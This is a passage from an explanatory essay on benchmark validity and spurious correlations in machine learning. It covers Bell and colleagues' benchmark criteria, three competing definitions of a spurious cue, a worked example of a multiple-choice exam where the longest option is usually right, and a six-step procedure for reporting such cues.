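Other benchmarks contain a known spurious correlation by design. Waterbirds consists of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is a system's accuracy on the combination of label and background it handles worst. If such benchmarks measured the same ability, they should rank methods in roughly the same order.

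Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that they do not. In published results for 22 methods, the best one on Waterbirds, called DFR, was second worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts. Scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

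- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

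K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model)].

The reweighted model is trained with more weight on cases from small groups, which discourages it from using the spurious cue. If the reweighted model gave an image's correct label a probability of 80% and the ordinary model gave it 30%, K for that image would be about 1, using natural logarithms. A K near zero means that discouraging the cue makes little difference. As a check, the researchers made a clone of Waterbirds with city and countryside backgrounds, and its K was 1.32, the same as the original's.

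| Benchmark | K | Spread of ordinary model's accuracy across groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

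ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. The result for Animals vs. Plants is reassuring, since Bell and colleagues built it to have no usable spurious correlation. The result for MultiNLI is less secure because it rests on a comparison of K for a language model with K for image networks, and Bell and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that such values are not comparable. They also stress that the makers of MultiNLI never intended it for this purpose.

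K is −0.47 on NICO++, so the reweighted model did worse than the ordinary one on the dataset's worst group. Accuracy differs a lot between the groups in NICO++, but probably for reasons other than a spurious correlation, which would explain why methods rank so differently there than on Waterbirds.

Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute K for their own data and use the best method from the benchmark with the closest K. Following this advice gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets. The gains were mostly small, and on MetaShift the recommended method scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for the method that was best on average over the valid benchmarks. Computing K and checking the first two requirements both require group labels, so neither can reveal a spurious feature that nobody has thought of.

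### Choosing a test by its result

These ways of selecting benchmarks are circular. A dataset passes the audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues only if relying on the suspect feature lowers accuracy. OODSelect picks the cases on which otherwise better models do worse. Bell and colleagues require ordinary training to fail on some group. Each criterion assumes the target-distribution definition, with the test set or its worst group as the target. A researcher who uses only benchmarks that pass will therefore find that spurious features are harmful, whether or not they are harmful elsewhere.

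The project's three papers describe spurious correlations differently, which makes it hard to see how much depends on this choice. The workshop paper calls them "non-causal", the audit calls them "unstable", and the subset study defines them as correlations that improve accuracy in distribution and reduce it elsewhere. A feature can fit the first two descriptions but not the third, as colour does when it agrees with the label 80% of the time. Under the audit's criterion, tasks like the 16 on which Nastl and Hardt found non-causal features helpful would probably count as misspecified. They would then be excluded from the evidence because non-causal features help on them, which is also why they are interesting.

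Testing whether a training method resists harmful cues requires data in which the cues do harm, so it is sensible to select benchmarks by that outcome. But using the same benchmarks to estimate how often such cues do harm would be a mistake, because they were selected for containing harmful cues.

To estimate how often such features do harm, a researcher has to choose the shift before seeing any scores, based on what is known to have changed. The natural interventions that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend can work this way. For example, a hospital could test a pneumothorax detector on newly arrived patients, because none of them has a chest drain yet, and compare it with a system that cannot use drains. If the two did equally well, that would suggest that using drains did not harm the detector on these patients, and would be no reason to discard the test.

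## Which definition should an evaluator use for a benchmark shortcut?

An evaluator who runs all three tests may get three different results for the same cue. Which result matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score, as it did for the three people who read the cow and camel program's 85% score.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, retell a story from animal psychology about rats that learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had apparently been telling apart slightly different colours, which was surprising because rats have at best crude colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer find their way.

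Their success was still a good guide to how they would do in the same maze the next day, because the smell would still be there, but it was no evidence that they could see the colours.

A forecast therefore requires the target-distribution definition. A claim of robustness, such as that the rats would succeed in mazes with other paints, requires the invariance definition. A claim about an ability requires a judgement about whether the cue belongs to that ability, which is close to the causal definition but not the same.

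Psychologists have the same problem with tests for people. They use the word "validity" for how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this idea to AI. They quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that one does not validate a test "but only a principle for making inferences". Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, express the idea as a formula:

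M(F) ∧ A → I.

M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference. A shortcut undermines the inference when it makes one of the assumptions in A false, and different inferences need different assumptions.

### An exam where the longest answer is usually right

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions about drug interactions, each with four options. Its authors worded the correct options more carefully, so the correct option is the longest in 900 questions. In the other 100, a wrong option is the longest. A system answers 88% of the 900 correctly and 28% of the 100, so its score is 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 28% = 82%.

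Suppose too that the developers have a version of the system that cannot use the length of the options and scores 64% on both kinds of question. If a share r of the questions in another exam conflict with the cue, and nothing else changes, the original system should score 88 − 60r percent.

| Exam | Questions where a wrong option is longest | Original system | Length-blind system |
|---|---|---|---|
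| Careless authors | 5% | 85% | 64% |
| The benchmark | 10% | 82% | 64% |
| More careful authors | 30% | 70% | 64% |
| Licensing exam | 50% | 58% | 64% |
| Length unrelated to the answer | 75% | 43% | 64% |
| Only conflicting questions | 100% | 28% | 64% |

Length is spurious on the causal definition because padding a wrong option does not make it right. It is spurious on the invariance definition if the stated set includes both the careless and the more careful authors. It is spurious on the target-distribution definition for any exam where more than 40% of the questions conflict with it, and useful for any exam where fewer do.

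### Forecasting a score

For a forecast, the causal verdict is the wrong guide. Someone who replaced the original system because length is not a cause would lose 18 points on further questions by the same authors. An evaluator could write:

> We expect the system to answer about 82% of new questions by the same authors correctly. On the licensing exam, where a wrong option is longest in half the questions, we expect about 58%, and the length-blind system should do better.

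The second sentence assumes that the system will still get 88% of one kind of question right and 28% of the other. If the licensing exam is also harder, 58% is too high. With only 100 conflicting questions, the 28% could be off by about 9 points in either direction, so the 58% could be off by 4 to 5 points, compared with about 2 for the published 82%. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

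The formula doesn't apply if the cue is missing from the intended use. A patient who types a question about two medicines doesn't supply answer options, so neither the 88% nor the 28% predicts how good the answer will be. An evaluator has to test the system on questions like the patient's.

Bean and colleagues give a real example of a feature that limits what benchmark scores can predict. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Scores on these problems may predict performance well on next year's exam, but they predict it poorly on problems with larger numbers.

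### Claiming robustness

A claim that a system is robust needs a list of the settings it covers. For the made-up benchmark, an evaluator could write:

> We tested the system on the exams listed below, in which a wrong option is longest in 5% to 30% of the questions. Its accuracy ranged from 85% to 70%. We make no claim about exams outside this range.

The last sentence matters because accuracy would fall to 43% on an exam where length had nothing to do with the answer.

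Which system is more robust also depends on what "robust" means. The length-blind system scores 64% everywhere, so its accuracy is more stable, but the original system never scores below 70% within the declared set, so its worst-case accuracy is higher. The invariance definition identifies length as a source of variation, but the evaluator still has to decide whether variation is worse than a lower score. The worst-case theorem does not decide this for the length-blind system, because it applies to cues that may shift without limit, and the declared set limits the shift.

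Evaluators sometimes limit their claims to how models rank, rather than how accurate they are. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to measure progress in image recognition. When other researchers collected a new test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it but stayed in the same order. ImageNet results therefore support claims about which model is better more strongly than claims about how often a model is right.

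Relying only on the ranking of systems would fail for the made-up benchmark, where the original system beats the length-blind one by 18 points but trails it by 6 on the licensing exam. A ranking holds after a shift only if the shift affects the competing systems in similar ways. When a cue's reliability changes, systems that use the cue to different degrees will be affected differently.

### Claiming an ability

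Now suppose the developers want to say that their system knows about drug interactions. A program that always picked the longest option would score 90% on the benchmark, 8 points more than the system, without any knowledge of drug interactions. Geirhos and colleagues recommend looking for simple baselines that do surprisingly well. They also adapt the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's 1903 rule for interpreting animal behaviour. In their version, nobody should credit a system with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its performance.

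*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a similar problem with benchmark questions that contain a hidden constraint, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. If the constraint matters in every question, a model that always chooses the option the constraint favours will appear to detect the constraint.

For a claim about ability, the 28% therefore matters most. It is close to the 25% expected from random guessing, though well above the 0% that a program would score by always picking the longest option. One simple possible explanation for both of the system's scores is that it works out the answer to 24% of the questions, picks the longest option on 60%, and guesses on the remaining 16%, which adds 4 points. It would then score 24 + 60 + 4 = 88% where the longest option is right and 24 + 4 = 28% where it is wrong.

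The evaluator can check this account by rewriting the options so that all four have the same length. If the account is right, the system would guess on 76% of the questions and score 24 + 76/4 = 43%. A higher score would mean that the system knows the answers to more than 24% of the questions and that length had been overriding some of that knowledge.

The conflicting questions might also be harder for reasons unrelated to length. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), which tests how models react to cues in multiple-choice questions, estimates a question's difficulty for one model from the share of other models that answer it correctly. It uses a neutral prompt for this, so the cue does not affect the estimate. This would not work on the drug questions as they stand, because their cue is part of the options. If the other models also favour long options, the conflicting questions will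 look difficult because of the cue itself. Equalising the lengths avoids this problem too. Until someone has done that, an evaluator could write:

> The score of 82% is not good evidence that the system knows about drug interactions. When the longest option was wrong, the system answered 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Does the cue belong to the ability?

Picking long options is not part of knowing about drugs, so the causal definition correctly classifies length as spurious. But it can misclassify other cues in either direction. It counts a tumour's shadow on an X-ray as spurious if the label comes from a tissue sample, although recognising such shadows is part of a radiologist's skill. It doesn't count the word "refrigerator" as spurious on a test of vision, although a model can use the word to answer without looking at the picture.

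An evaluator who makes an ability claim therefore has to decide which ways of getting the right answer count as having the ability. Geirhos and colleagues call these the intended solution. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would do well on a shuffled test, so a high score would not show which rule the network had learned. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures that broke the pattern. Most people would say that shape was the intended solution, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is "in the eye of the beholder".

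An evaluator could try to make the judgement less personal by asking what a competent human would do. This works well for telling stars from moons, but not for every task. Geirhos and colleagues note that intended solutions to complex problems are mostly impossible to formalise, and that in medicine people may want a system to do better than humans. Bell and Wang add that visual perception differs between societies, so there is no single human standard.

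The judgement also changes with the task, as it did for birds sorted by habitat. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a tench, a kind of fish. The person is irrelevant to the photograph's only label, "tench", but would matter if the task were to find pictures of fishing trips.

A model can be wrong to rely only on one cue, even if that cue is part of the ability being tested. Standard image networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a legitimate sign of what an animal is, and Geirhos and colleagues object to the networks ignoring shape, not to their using texture. An evaluator who only sorts cues into permitted and forbidden would miss this failure.

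Claims about broader abilities need more evidence. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which one can measure directly, such as accuracy on graduate-level science questions, from a construct, which one can't, such as "general reasoning". A claim about general reasoning requires evidence that the score rises and falls with scores on other tests of reasoning and not with, say, scores on tests of memory. They found no such evidence in the paper that introduced the science benchmark GPQA, but they stress that a score that fails to support a broad claim may still support a narrower one. The 82% remains a reasonable forecast of accuracy on more questions by the same question writers, whether or not it reflects ability in pharmacology.

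Benchmark makers often don't do this work. In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it. The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. It is also rough because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark can also understate an ability. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a specific output format, so a model with the tested ability could still fail an item.

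### The case for one definition

If evaluators choose a definition to suit each claim, "spurious" will mean different things in different reports. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* presents the alternative of judging every correlation by whether the feature is relevant to the intended task. It starts from the premise that researchers have missed one another's work because they studied the same fault under several names.

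A single definition also keeps developers from choosing whichever of the three makes their system look best. Otherwise, the developers of the drug system could call length "not spurious for our use" and investigate no further.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick objected to dividing validity into separate types and wanted one concept that also covered the social consequences of using a test. Denny Borsboom and colleagues later proposed a much narrower concept, in which a test is valid only if the thing it is meant to measure exists and causes the differences in scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies Borsboom's view to HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models refuse harmful requests, so it begins by examining whether "harmful refusal" is a single trait. This question is useful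 for an ability claim because, if no such trait exists, removing every shortcut from the benchmark would not make the score a measure of it.

Asking whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure is less useful for a forecast. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues depart from Borsboom and Messick because they think the use of a score determines what evidence it needs. In their example, a system's accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems might reliably predict its accuracy on college linear algebra. Someone could then use one to forecast the other, even if nobody agreed on whether the problems measure "mathematical reasoning".

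The farmer whose cows and camels stand on different ground is a harder case for a single definition. If the intended task is to recognise animals by their appearance, the background is spurious, and a farmer who therefore avoids using it loses 8 points of accuracy. A defender of the single definition could reply that the farmer's intended task is to sort the animals on this farm by any means that works. But then whether the background is spurious depends on the farmer's purpose, as Bell and Wang say it always does, and the evaluator still has to choose which task counts as the intended one.

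An evaluator might still choose the definition that gives the most convenient result. They can guard against this by stating the claim before seeing the scores and publishing the verdicts under all three definitions.

Eisenstein argues that no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness is possible without knowledge of the subject. That knowledge can be less than a complete causal model. For example, it is enough to know that swapping one actor's name for another should not change whether a film review is favourable, even if some actors' names appear mostly in favourable reviews.

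For the drug benchmark, the causal verdict requires knowing that making an answer longer doesn't make it truer. The invariance verdict requires knowing how different authors write exams, and the target verdict requires knowing something about the licensing exam. An evaluator may have only some of this knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about the licensing exam can still publish the 88% and the 28%, and a reader who knows the exam can calculate the forecast from them.

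### A procedure

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt a four-step procedure from educational testing: define the inference, specify the conditions under which it is valid, gather evidence for and against them, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. For a suspected shortcut, the evaluator can follow these steps:

1. Name the claim. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template, in which one measures the amount of a concept in a population of instances. An example is the share of correct answers (amount) about drug interactions (concept) among the questions (instances) on next year's licensing exam (population). This step goes wrong when the claim grows after the scores arrive, for instance from "82% on this benchmark" to "knows pharmacology".

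2. Name the cue, precisely enough to sort each item into those that agree with it and those that conflict. The obvious danger is a cue that nobody has thought of. Another is a cue that goes with something else. The longest option may also be the most carefully qualified one, and a system that looks for qualifications will not respond to a wrong option that someone has padded with empty words.

3. Declare the environments, and explain why the cue might behave differently in them. This step goes wrong when the environments are too alike or when the evaluator chooses them by their results. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good out-of-distribution test should have a clear shift, a well-defined intended solution, and a majority of current models that struggle with it. Their last condition suits a search for weaknesses, but not an estimate of the range of accuracy.

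4. Describe the target, including how often the cue will mislead there and how much harm a mistake does. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues advise deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, and demanding stronger evidence for medical triage than for puzzle games. The description can be wrong from the start or go out of date. If the writers of the licensing exam learn that systems favour long options, they may start padding the wrong ones.

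5. Give the verdict on each definition, with the figures behind it and their margins of error. Outsiders often cannot check this step, because they see only the total. Nobody can split 82% into 88% and 28% without the result for each question, which is one reason to publish such results, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends. The step also goes wrong when a missing test counts as a pass. Without the length-blind system or something like it, the developers have no verdict on the target-distribution definition, and they should write "not tested" instead of "not spurious".

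6. Report any disagreement, and narrow the claim to fit. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies on how to evaluate AI, found broad agreement that reporting is a weak point. For the drug benchmark, the report could be short:

> An option's length does not affect whether it is correct, and the correlation between the two varies across the exams we tested. Using length raises accuracy on exams where a wrong option is longest in fewer than 40% of the questions, and lowers it on the licensing exam. We therefore claim 82% accuracy on questions by the same authors, and do not claim that the system knows about drug interactions.

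The most likely mistake at this last step is to decide by counting how many definitions agree. For questions by the same authors, length is spurious under two of the three definitions, but that is no reason to lower the forecast of 82%. An accurate forecast is also no reason to believe that the system knows the subject.
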